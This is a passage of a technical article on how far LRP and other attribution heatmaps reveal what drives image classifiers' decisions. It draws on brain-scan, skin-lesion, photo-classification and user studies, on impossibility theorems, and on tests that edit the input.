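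Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. In one of their examples, x₁ = y − x₂, and the best model adds the two inputs to recover the target y. If x₂ changes in the world, x₁ changes with it and the output stays the same. But the model does use x₂ in the sense that its output changes when the recorded value of x₂ changes by itself, through a typing error or a faulty sensor.

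Association is also harder to define than the two-variable case suggests. In the example with s₁ and s₂, x₁ by itself has no association with the class either, because s₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever x₁ is. The same is true of each pixel of the shapes in the XOR task. A strict test of one feature at a time would reject these features along with the suppressor. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features that they linked to the class when they constructed the data, but real photographs aren't constructed this way.

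The dispute doesn't divide the field into supporters and opponents of LRP. Klaus-Robert Müller is an author of the original LRP paper, of PatternAttribution and of the benchmark with 8-by-8 images. Much of the disagreement disappears once the question is specific. For the classifier with weights (1, −1.01), which is 97% accurate with both inputs, the answers are:

| Question | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
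| Does its value alone indicate the class? | Yes | No |
| Can changing only its recorded value switch the answer? | Yes | Yes |
| How accurate is the classifier without it? | 50% | 87% |
| Would changing it in the world change the true class? | No | No |

The pattern shows which variables carry information about the class. The weights show whether changing a variable can switch the predicted class. LRP shows this less reliably, because x₂ has zero relevance at (1, 0) even though changing it to 2 switches the class. Measuring how much accuracy the classifier loses without a variable requires removing that variable, and predicting the effect of a treatment requires knowledge of causes that none of these methods provides.

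Whoever runs the classifier has good reason to care about x₂. If the noise in the two inputs stopped being correlated, perhaps because a technician moved a sensor, subtracting x₂ would add noise instead of removing it. Accuracy would fall from 97% to 81%, below the 87% that x₁ achieves alone. Someone who saw only the pattern (1, 0), computed before the change, would not know about this risk.

LRP could draw attention to x₂, and labelled data can then help show whether such a feature is a suppressor or a shortcut. If the feature alone predicts the class, it may be a shortcut or a legitimate sign of the class. If it doesn't, it may be a suppressor or part of an interaction, and the next step is to test it together with the other features.

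## Brain scans and skin lesions, where the place is shown but not the deciding property

A heatmap can mark a gull's legs without showing whether their colour, length or posture mattered. This limitation is easy to see in medical images because doctors have names for the properties they look for.

### The hippocampus in Alzheimer's scans

Alzheimer's disease destroys brain tissue, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows this loss, called atrophy. The hippocampus, a small structure in the temporal lobe, is strongly affected, so doctors use its volume as a sign of the disease. In *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) trained a network to distinguish patients from healthy people and used LRP to explain its individual decisions.

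The study used 969 scans of 193 patients and 151 healthy people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a research database, each warped to fit a reference brain. The network had four convolutional blocks and two fully connected layers. It classified 88% of the test scans correctly, and none of the people in those scans appeared in the training data.

The main analysis used the z-plus rule to explain the network's Alzheimer's score for every person, including healthy people. On average, patients' heatmaps contained much more relevance than those of healthy people. Guided backpropagation, used for comparison, produced strong heatmaps for both groups, and the strongest for people the network had misclassified. Böhle and colleagues conclude that LRP shows the evidence for the disease in a particular person, while guided backpropagation shows where a small change would affect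 the output.

Conservation explains part of this contrast. Healthy people typically score below 0.5 for Alzheimer's on a scale from 0 to 1, so LRP has less relevance to distribute. The researchers didn't compute heatmaps for the "healthy" score. Since z-plus heatmaps of photographs are often nearly the same for every class, the marked places may not be evidence for one diagnosis over the other.

Böhle and colleagues added up the relevance in each region of a brain atlas. Large regions collect more relevance because of their size, so they also divided each sum by the region's volume and, separately, by the average sum for healthy people. Compared with the healthy average, the hippocampus and several other parts of the temporal lobe stood out. Patients differed a great deal. In one, the relevance was mostly in the temporal lobe, and in another it was largely in frontal areas.

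Among correctly recognised patients, a smaller hippocampus tended to receive more relevance, with a correlation of −0.56. For guided backpropagation, the correlation was 0.10, indistinguishable from zero. Giving more weight to negative contributions weakened the correlation to −0.36 for the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1.

This correlation is the study's best evidence that the heatmaps follow the disease in individual patients, but hippocampal volume accounts for only about 31% of the variation in relevance. Patients with a small hippocampus may also have more advanced disease and a higher score, which would raise their relevance throughout the brain. One way to check would be to correlate hippocampal volume with the relevance of unrelated regions.

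Böhle and colleagues caution that a heatmap shows which voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a scan) contributed to a decision, but not why. The network may have learned filters for atrophy or for the shapes of particular structures. It may also use a pattern in the hippocampus as evidence only when another region looks a certain way. A clinician would find the hippocampus a plausible place to look in each of these cases.

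### Skull-stripping

Before training such networks, researchers often skull-strip the scans, using a program to remove everything outside the brain. This removes features that a network might otherwise rely on. In *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022) computed heatmaps with deep Taylor decomposition and found that features outside the brain were crucial to an Alzheimer's classifier. But skull-stripping also gives the brain a sharp outline against an empty background, and a network could learn from that outline.

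In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility on 990 ADNI scans of patients and 990 of healthy people of similar age and sex. They prepared eight versions of every scan, four with the skull and four without. In each group of four, one version had the full range of brightness. In the other three, each voxel had one of two values, depending on whether it was brighter than a low, medium or high threshold. The two-valued versions preserve outlines but remove the contrast between grey and white matter.

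For each version they trained up to 30 networks, using ten divisions of the data and three sets of starting weights. They also tested the networks on Austrian scans from outside ADNI. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

| Brightness values | ADNI, skull kept | ADNI, skull removed | Austrian, skull kept | Austrian, skull removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full range | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
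| Two, low threshold | 62.5 | 78.1 | 52.5 | 58.5 |
| Two, medium threshold | 72.7 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 52.2 |
| Two, high threshold | 78.0 | 81.6 | 69.5 | about 68 |

On the ADNI scans, skull-stripping raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, and reducing the stripped scans to two values lowered it by at most 3.5 points. In z-plus heatmaps for the skull-stripped scans, most of the relevance lay along the tissue boundary. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on the brain's volume and outline, not on tissue texture. They call this a shortcut because the preprocessing introduced the outline.

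The experiment shows that a network can reach this accuracy without texture. A heatmap could not show this, because relevance along an edge might come from the edge's position, its contrast or the texture beside it. But each version of the scans had its own networks, so the results don't show that a network trained on the full range of brightness ignores texture. The heatmaps of the stripped two-valued scans matched those of the stripped full-range scans only loosely, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.58 and an overlap of only about 16% between the areas containing the top 10% of relevance.

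Whether the outline is a shortcut is also debatable. A shrunken brain is a real sign of Alzheimer's, and skull-stripping may make the shrinkage easier to detect. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* reports a similar gain from skull-stripping, from 78.2% to 82.0% on MRI scans, and attributes it to removing irrelevant information. The gain alone is consistent with either explanation.

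The Austrian scans are a better test, since a shortcut should fail on new data. The advantage of skull-stripping almost vanished on them, and two of the stripped two-valued versions fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. Tinauer and colleagues found that brain volumes in the stripped Austrian scans were systematically offset from those in ADNI, which could explain the fall. But two of the versions with the skull also fell to about 52%, although their volumes showed no such offset, so skull-stripping can't be the whole cause. The Austrian patients and healthy people also came from separate studies, whose differences may have affected the results. There is good evidence that the benefit of skull-stripping didn't transfer, but weaker evidence that the outline was the cause.

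### Symmetry

Dermatologists often check for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with the ABCD rule. *The Skincare project, an interactive deep learning system for differential diagnosis* (2020) lists its four criteria as asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and a diameter of more than 6 mm. Asymmetry is a relation between the two halves of a lesion, so unlike an irregular stretch of border, it has no single location in the image.

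A tiny network shows what LRP can do with such a relation. Let l be 1 if the lesion has a bulge on the left and 0 if not, and let r be the same for the right. The network scores symmetry with

h₁ = ReLU(l − r)

h₂ = ReLU(r − l)

s = 2 − h₁ − h₂

The rival class has a constant logit of 1.5, so the network chooses the symmetric class exactly when l and r are equal. The z rule gives these relevances for s:

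| Left bulge | Right bulge | Score | Relevance of left | Relevance of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With two bulges, symmetry decides the class, but neither bulge receives any relevance because both hidden neurons are off and the whole score comes from the bias. With one bulge, the heatmap marks that bulge as evidence against the class. A reader would naturally conclude that bulges lower the score, although adding a second one would restore it to 2. Another network might compute symmetry in a way that gives relevance to the entire outline, and the reader would then have to guess whether the outline's length, colour or shape mattered.

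Editing the picture settled the case of the horse tag, but it is difficult here. Reimers, Runge and Denzler point out in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* that making a lesion less symmetric also changes its area, average colour and border length. There are infinitely many ways to do it, and each changes these properties differently.

### The conditional dependence test

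Reimers and colleagues therefore left the images alone and looked for a statistical relationship across many of them. Their method needs only the classifier's outputs and has four steps:

1. Choose a property and measure it in every image. For symmetry, they counted the perpendicular axes about which the lesion's outline was nearly symmetric.
2. Run the classifier on every image and record its score for one class.
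3. Hold the true class fixed, so that the comparison is between images of the same class.
4. Test whether the property and the score are still statistically dependent. If they are, the method counts the property as relevant to the classifier.

The third step matters because a property can vary with the score without influencing it. Suppose 80% of the lesions in one class and 20% in another are symmetric, the classes are equally common, and the classifier uses only colour. It gives every lesion of the first class a score of 0.9 and every lesion of the second 0.1. Symmetric lesions then average 0.74 and the others 0.26, although symmetry does not affect the score. Within the first class, both kinds of lesion average 0.9, so the score no longer varies with symmetry.

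The inference from dependence to influence relies on Reichenbach's common cause principle, which states that if two quantities are dependent, either one causes the other or a third causes both. The classifier's score can't cause the lesion's symmetry, because the lesion comes first. In the researchers' model of how a classifier works, the true class is the only possible common cause, and the third step removes its effect. The remaining explanation is that the property influences the score.

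The researchers tested this on artificial images of a box or a cross with added noise. Seven small patterns occurred in every box and in no cross, so any one of them was enough to tell the classes apart. The network had a single filter and could learn only one pattern, which they could read from its weights. Across all images, each of the seven patterns explained at least 97.8% of the variance in the output. When they held the class fixed, only the pattern in the filter remained significantly related to the output.

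They then tested a prize-winning skin lesion classifier. Its score for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, depended on symmetry (p = 0.022, where p is the probability that a relationship this strong would arise by chance). They found no such dependence for its melanoma score (p = 0.632), which is surprising because asymmetry is the first item in a rule for detecting melanoma. A heatmap of either score could have highlighted the lesion and looked sensible to a dermatologist.

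The positive result could still be chance, since it came from one of two tests and its p-value was just above 0.02. The negative result doesn't prove that the classifier ignores symmetry when it scores melanoma, because a test can miss a weak relationship.

A score can also depend on a property that does not influence it. The model assumes that all other properties are independent of the one under test, but real properties rarely are. If symmetric keratoses tend to be smaller than asymmetric ones and the classifier uses size, its score will depend on symmetry even within the class. Measuring size and holding it fixed as well would help, but nobody can do this for every property. The artificial images avoided the problem because their noise was independent from pixel to pixel.

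Even a sound positive result describes the classifier's general behaviour rather than its decision about one patient. It shows that the score varies with symmetry, but this isn't enough to make symmetry a boundary cue, because a change in symmetry might not switch the diagnosis. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features*, later used such tests to examine whether two skin lesion classifiers relied on the ABCD criteria or on biases in the data.

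### Size, position and number

An object's position raises the same difficulty. A heatmap puts an object's relevance where the object is, whether or not the classifier would have scored it differently somewhere else. In their 2020 paper, Reimers and colleagues tested position and area in two classifiers for MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. The table gives the number of kinds for which each property was relevant to the score:

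| Property | ML-GCN classifier | SRN classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |

Area mattered for almost every kind of object, as expected if large objects are easier to recognise. The low numbers for horizontal position also make sense for the first classifier, because its training included randomly mirrored photographs. Vertical position is harder to interpret because objects low in a photograph are often closer to the camera and therefore appear larger, so some of these results may be due to area.

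The same paper examined a classifier that distinguishes white-crowned from white-throated sparrows. People tell them apart by the white throat and the yellow patches between eye and beak. The researchers measured the area and average hue of both markings in 120 photographs and found no dependence between any of these four properties and the classifier's score. A heatmap highlighting the head would have suggested to a birdwatcher that the classifier used these markings. But 120 photographs is a small sample, and hue is a poor measure of a white patch because pure white has no hue.

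As another example, suppose a network responds only to the number of identical dots in an image and treats every dot alike. Any ordinary propagation rule must then give all the dots the same relevance. After scaling for display, three equally bright dots can look the same whether the network requires at least one dot, at least three or an odd number. To find out which it requires, one would have to test it on images with other numbers of dots.

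### Concept relevance propagation

A network's intermediate layers may contain neurons that respond to a particular colour or shape. LRP computes relevances for these neurons as it works back to the pixels, but an ordinary heatmap merges them. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents a method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), that keeps them separate. CRP usually works with channels, each of which is the output of one convolutional filter at all positions in the image.

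CRP starts like LRP. At a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every channel except the selected one to zero and then continues to the pixels:

relevance sent from neuron j to input i = (zᵢⱼ/zⱼ) · δⱼ · Rⱼ

Here δⱼ is 1 for neurons in the selected channel and 0 for the others. In the small network from the first section, x₁ had a relevance of 8.5 and x₂ of −4.5. Keeping only h₁ gives (9, −3), and keeping only h₂ gives (−0.5, −1.5). These add up to the ordinary heatmap, so CRP divides the same relevance more finely.

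These separate heatmaps show where a channel contributed but not what it responds to. Achtibat and colleagues therefore collect other images in which the channel received the most relevance and crop them to the relevant parts. They choose these images by relevance instead of activation because a channel can respond strongly to an image without contributing to the prediction.

In a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap marked the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but could not show whether colour or shape mattered. The example images for one important channel all showed red things, and those for another showed dark eyes. The most relevant channel responded to dots, and its relevance came from the bird's spotted body. This suggests that colour and texture both contributed.

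An example with buttons comes closer to showing what separates two classes. Achtibat and colleagues found several channels in VGG-16 that were active at the same places on both remote controls and laptops. Two responded to round buttons and one to rectangular keyboard keys. When they explained the class "remote control" for a picture of a remote control, the round-button channels had positive relevance and the keyboard channel had negative relevance. For the class "laptop" and a picture of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. The buttons are relevant in both pictures, but their shape helps tell the classes apart.

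The comparison used a different picture for each class and explained one class score at a time, so it doesn't measure how much the shape contributed to the difference between the two logits. Starting CRP from that difference on a single picture would measure that contribution.

Researchers can also experiment on a network by switching off its internal channels. In a photograph of a safe, several channels responded to a watermark across the middle. Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence. They concluded that the watermark had helped the network recognise the safe but wasn't necessary. One of the channels also responded to the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spiders' webs, so removing it permanently could harm legitimate predictions.

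#### Evidence from users and limits

Achtibat and colleagues also asked people without special training whether a black border around an image had affected a classifier's prediction. One of two classifiers had learned to use the border. Each group of 25 participants saw explanations from a single method. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of the five methods:

| Method | Border used | Border not used |
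|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 |

Participants did significantly better with CRP than with any other method, including ordinary LRP. But they still said the classifier had used the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it hadn't, and they rated CRP the least clear of the five methods. They also knew in advance which feature to look for. Because the border occupies its own part of the image, participants mostly had to judge location. The study therefore doesn't test whether CRP helps people choose between two properties in the same place, such as the colour and shape of an eye.

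CRP also assumes that each channel stands for one concept, though Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that several channels may share a concept. People still have to name the concept by looking at the examples. If all the examples show round red berries, the channel could respond to redness, roundness or both. A relation such as symmetry appears as a separate concept only if some part of the network represents it separately. CRP uses the same propagation rules as LRP, so it also has their faults.

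### Validation in pathology

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, August 2026) reviews more than 100 studies in pathology, where networks classify microscope images of tissue. Its recommendations treat where a marked region is, whether it influenced the output and what it means as separate questions. They recommend LRP for estimating how much each feature contributed, but state that neither LRP nor other attribution methods establish by themselves that a marked region influenced the output. A region may receive relevance only because it is correlated with the feature that influenced the output.

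They ask for three kinds of evidence beyond the heatmap:

- Changing the marked region should change the prediction.
- The network should respond to features that pathologists recognise, such as dead tissue or a particular arrangement of glands.
- The explanations should remain consistent across hospitals, scanners and staining methods.

Innani and colleagues advise making realistic changes to the image, such as blurring a region or filling it with neighbouring tissue, because black patches don't resemble anything in a real tissue sample and can mislead the network. They also recommend reporting the propagation rule and using at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method. If the two disagree, researchers should describe the disagreement, which may indicate a fault in one method or an ambiguous case.

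One of their suggested measures, remove and retrain (ROAR), deletes the most relevant pixels from the images and trains a new network on what remains. If accuracy falls sharply, the deleted pixels contained information that the rest of the image couldn't replace. As with the two-valued brain scans, the result shows what a new network can learn, and the original network may have used something else.

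Changing a region also doesn't identify the property that mattered. Blurring the edge of a gland changes its outline, texture and apparent size together, much as editing a lesion's symmetry does. The second kind of evidence is meant to address this, but it needs experts to label the relevant features. Labeling is expensive, and pathologists don't always agree on the labels. Innani and colleagues found only a few studies that combined all three kinds of evidence.

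## Whether a heatmap tells people what would change the decision

Someone who understands how a classifier decides should be able to predict its answer for a new image, or for the same image after a change. Researchers can therefore test heatmaps by asking people to make these predictions.

### A user study with LRP

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) ran this test with LRP in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their classifier was a VGG-16 network adapted to PASCAL VOC, with a separate yes/no answer for each kind of object. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, each looked at the same 14 photographs and predicted whether the network would detect a cat (in seven) or a horse (in the other seven).

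To learn how the network behaved, participants saw 12 similar training photographs beside each test photograph. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and falsely detected it in the other three. Half the participants also saw LRP heatmaps of the examples, made with the alpha-beta rule (α = 2, β = 1). Nobody saw a heatmap of the test photograph, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

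Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one answer out of 14, and the heatmaps didn't make people more confident. The network detected the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, four of them wrongly, so someone who always answered "detected" would have scored 71%. Participants didn't know these proportions, but their lower scores show how little they had learned about the network.

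Across both groups, participants predicted an average of 79.4% of the network's correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses. These figures probably describe the group with heatmaps, because together with the 79.4% they give an overall score of 60.6%. If so, the heatmaps helped mainly with the network's errors, though people still predicted those less accurately than a coin toss would.

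Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features they listed could be located in the image, such as ears, legs, fur or a saddle, compared with 54.6% without heatmaps. For horses, people with heatmaps more often named legs, tail, belly and outline, while those without more often named the background and colour. The study didn't establish which of these features the network used, so the heatmaps may have helped people or distracted them. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may lead people to overlook general properties such as contrast and lighting, which don't belong to particular pixels.

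They also found that heatmaps of missed animals were almost useless. These heatmaps usually highlight very little, and they can't show the feature whose absence caused the miss. Even when a heatmap marks a feature, people can't tell how far the score would fall without that feature, or whether it matters only in combination with another.

### Later user studies

A misleading heatmap can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability*, a 2025 thesis, describes an experiment in which 1,150 participants studied five examples and then predicted a classifier's output for seven new ones. One group saw heatmaps of whatever stood out in the image, regardless of the classifier, and predicted the classifier's output less well than people who saw no heatmaps. This control condition didn't use LRP, but LRP heatmaps that mostly cover conspicuous objects could mislead people in the same way.

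Several recent studies test whether people can recognise a class or object from a heatmap, not whether they can tell what would change the decision. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people which class a heatmap showed. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 people to name the object from a heatmap and a masked image, and then to choose the clearest heatmap. A heatmap that covers a whole gull would do well in both studies without showing whether leg colour affects the decision. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls it confirmation bias when people trust a heatmap that marks the object they expect.

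*See What I Mean?* (2025) studies how people read LRP heatmaps, displayed in three colour schemes. In its model, people first notice the most prominent red area, then interpret it using what they know about the classifier and the data. That area may be evidence that two classes share, as in the earlier two-logit example, so people can easily draw the wrong conclusion about the class boundary.

Like the 2020 study, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) has participants predict an AI's decisions. They do this for 20 time series and describe the pattern they think the AI uses. Neither expertise nor visual intuition helps with this task, which removes a weakness of the 2020 study, where people could guess many answers just by seeing a clear picture of a cat. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses a similar design for images, with a control group that sees no explanations. The 2020 study remains the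 most direct evidence among these for LRP itself, but its questions were about new photographs, not about how changing a photograph would affect the decision.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A person who checks a classifier for shortcuts usually doesn't know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations revealed shortcuts planted in the training images of one class. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The classifiers were a small six-layer network and ResNet-50.

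To confirm that a network relied on a shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the shortcut's class. They compared networks in which more than 85% of these images switched with normal networks in which fewer than 10% did. In the shortcut networks, adding the planted feature was therefore enough to change the decision for most of these images.

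The attribution methods were the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. LRP wasn't among them. Its closest relative in the test is guided backpropagation, which resembles the z-plus rule in discarding negative values on the way back. These are the average similarities (SSIM) for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
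|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network with normal network, tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Shortcut network with normal network, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when the network relied on it and, to a lesser extent, when it didn't. For dog breeds, the gradient heatmap matched the tag better in the normal network (0.76) than in the shortcut network (0.71). Clark and colleagues found the same kind of false alarm with LRP in 2026. With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

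The last row represents the case where someone has no tagged images to inspect. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps wouldn't alert this person to the shortcut. The high value for guided backpropagation supports this conclusion. The other three values are below 0.4, which by their own guide means weak similarity, so those heatmaps did differ between the networks. But heatmaps from two normal networks might differ just as much, and without that comparison we can't tell from these values whether the heatmaps would alert the person. The stronger argument for their conclusion is that a heatmap can't mark a tag that isn't in the image.

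This also explains why the result doesn't contradict the discovery of the source tag in horse photographs. Nobody suspected that tag, but many of the photographs contained it, and the researchers used heatmaps to explain the horse score. Adebayo and colleagues recommend the same conditions for confirming a suspected shortcut. The image should contain the shortcut, and the heatmap should explain the class that the shortcut favours.

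They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among people who hadn't been warned about shortcuts, the shortcut network got a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, so the heatmaps made people more doubtful but not enough to reject the network. With SmoothGrad, the median was still 3 among people who had been warned. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV, a concept-based method, clearly rejected the network, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images, so the user has to think of the tag first.

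*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all. It measures how well explanations distinguish networks with a shortcut from networks without one, a comparison that someone with only one classifier can't make.

### Data in which only one feature can decide

Planting a feature in the training data doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise this objection to earlier benchmarks in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, including Yang's (2019) in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. In Yang's benchmark, an object that predicted the label was supposed to receive high attribution, but a network could have relied on the background alone.

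Zhou and colleagues avoided this by taking photographs of two easily confused bird species and randomly giving each photograph one of two labels with equal probability. They then altered only the photographs with one of the labels, by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. Since the birds no longer had any relation to the label, a network could do better than chance only by using the alteration. Of 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%.

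For these networks, nearly all the attribution should fall on the altered area, but none of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently put it there. SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others, did best, with 69% of the absolute attribution in areas that covered 40% of the image on average. The methods also marked a watermark better when it was present than when its absence decided the class, a case similar to the missing strokes and names in the earlier examples.

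The measure is stricter than visual inspection. If a watermark covers 5% of an image and each of its pixels gets ten times as much attribution as each pixel outside it, its share is only 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or 34%, though anyone looking at the heatmap would still notice it.

This experiment didn't test LRP, but *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) tested four composite LRP rules on a related problem. The networks predicted a property of one brain structure from a scan, so the relevant region was known. For the volume of the hippocampus, the rate of false positives outside the relevant region was between 0.41 and 0.72 with LRP and 0.00 with SmoothGrad. For the brightness of the pallidum, it was between 0.11 and 0.45 with LRP and 0.01 with SmoothGrad. Adding the flat rule at the input lowered the LRP rates but didn't come close to eliminating the errors. Someone who expected every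 marked region to affect the prediction would often have been wrong.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attribution methods can't reliably answer such questions. They consider a reader who knows a feature's attribution and wants to infer how the model responds when that feature changes near its present value. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

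- A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for a set of baseline inputs.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its value and that some baseline inputs lie outside this range. The possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow straight lines further away, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do.

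A model with one feature shows the problem. A complete method then has no choice, because the attribution must be the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0:

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Attribution | Score at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
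| 1 − x up to 0.5, then x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |

The feature has an attribution of 1 in three models, but increasing it raises one model's score, lowers another's and leaves the third's unchanged. The model in the last row equals x when x is above 0.5, yet the feature's attribution there is 0.

The theorem shows that no rule for reading the attributions avoids this problem. If a rule is guaranteed to recognise rising scores 80% of the time, it can be guaranteed to recognise falling ones at most 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Explaining the difference between two logits doesn't help, because the scores in the table could themselves be such differences.

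This worst-case result shows that misleading models exist, not that training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. However, each question about an image concerned a single pixel, while a person reading a heatmap wants to know about a leg or a tag. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for simple functions of correlated features, and recommends attributing the output to groups of features.

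### LRP and the theorem's assumptions

Bilodeau and colleagues didn't test LRP, and it doesn't generally meet their definition of completeness. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), LRP redistributes the prediction itself and has only an implicit baseline. Biases and the epsilon rule can also absorb part of the total relevance.

The relevances add up to the difference from a baseline if the score at the baseline is zero, as it is for a ReLU network without biases and an all-zero baseline. But doubling the input of such a network always doubles its score, so with one input feature it can't compute any of the bent lines in the table. This class of models is too limited for the theorem to apply.

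Linearity fails under some propagation rules. Consider a network whose inputs are never negative:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

s = h₁ − h₂

The score is always x₁, so x₂ has no effect on it. At (1, 1), the z-plus rule sends the whole score of 1 to h₁, which divides it equally between the inputs, so x₂ gets half the relevance. It would get none in a network that passes x₁ straight to the output. As in the earlier example with three multiplied inputs, the result depends on how the network computes the function, so the rule lacks what Sarpong and Commey call implementation invariance. The z rule correctly gives x₁ a relevance of 1 and x₂ a relevance of 0 here.

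So the theorem doesn't cover z-plus, but this is no argument for the rule. ReLU networks can compute the first three models in the table as

ReLU(x)

3 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

2 · ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

At x = 1, the z-plus rule gives x a relevance of 1 in all three, so a reader can't tell whether increasing x would raise the score, lower it or do nothing. The z rule gives 1, −1 and 0, which correctly shows the effect of a small change. This agrees with another result by Bilodeau and colleagues, that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. For larger changes, the z rule can mislead too. Where it gives −1, setting x to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0, although the negative relevance suggests that removing x would raise it.

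Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a broader negative result. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could still be the one being explained. Neither gradients nor counterfactuals are informative if the model can be any differentiable function. A counterfactual image tests one change to one input, which reveals little about how the model behaves elsewhere.

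### Checks that settle a reading

The reliable way to find out what would change a decision is to change the input and run the classifier again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many attempts this takes in a simple case. If someone tries n random values of one feature, the probability of detecting an effect is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the range of the values, ε is the smallest effect that counts, and L is the fastest rate at which the score can change. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of detection. There are no false alarms, because the test reports an effect only after observing one. But the cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and their example with ten pixels takes about 20,000 evaluations. Nobody can test every combination of pixels in a photograph, so a heatmap can still be useful for choosing which cue to test.

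If removing a cue changes the decision, the decision depends on that cue, as with the source tag on the horse photograph. If nothing changes, the decision may still depend on it. For example, if a network detects a horse whenever it finds either a tag or a rider, removing one has no effect while the other is present. Zhou and colleagues point out that tests that remove one feature at a time miss such cues. Removing each feature separately and then both together solves this problem.

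Adding the cue to images from another class shows whether it is enough to switch the model's answer. The share of images that switch shows how widely the effect holds. Adebayo and colleagues used this share to identify their shortcut networks. To compare two particular classes, the test should use only images from one and count only switches to the other.

*Swapping the cue* suits properties that every image has in some form. To test leg colour, one could swap the leg colours between photographs of a herring gull and a yellow-legged gull, changing nothing else. If the classifier's two answers also swap, leg colour is a boundary cue for these photographs. Traces of editing are unlikely to explain the result, because both photographs had the same kind of edit but their answers moved in opposite directions.

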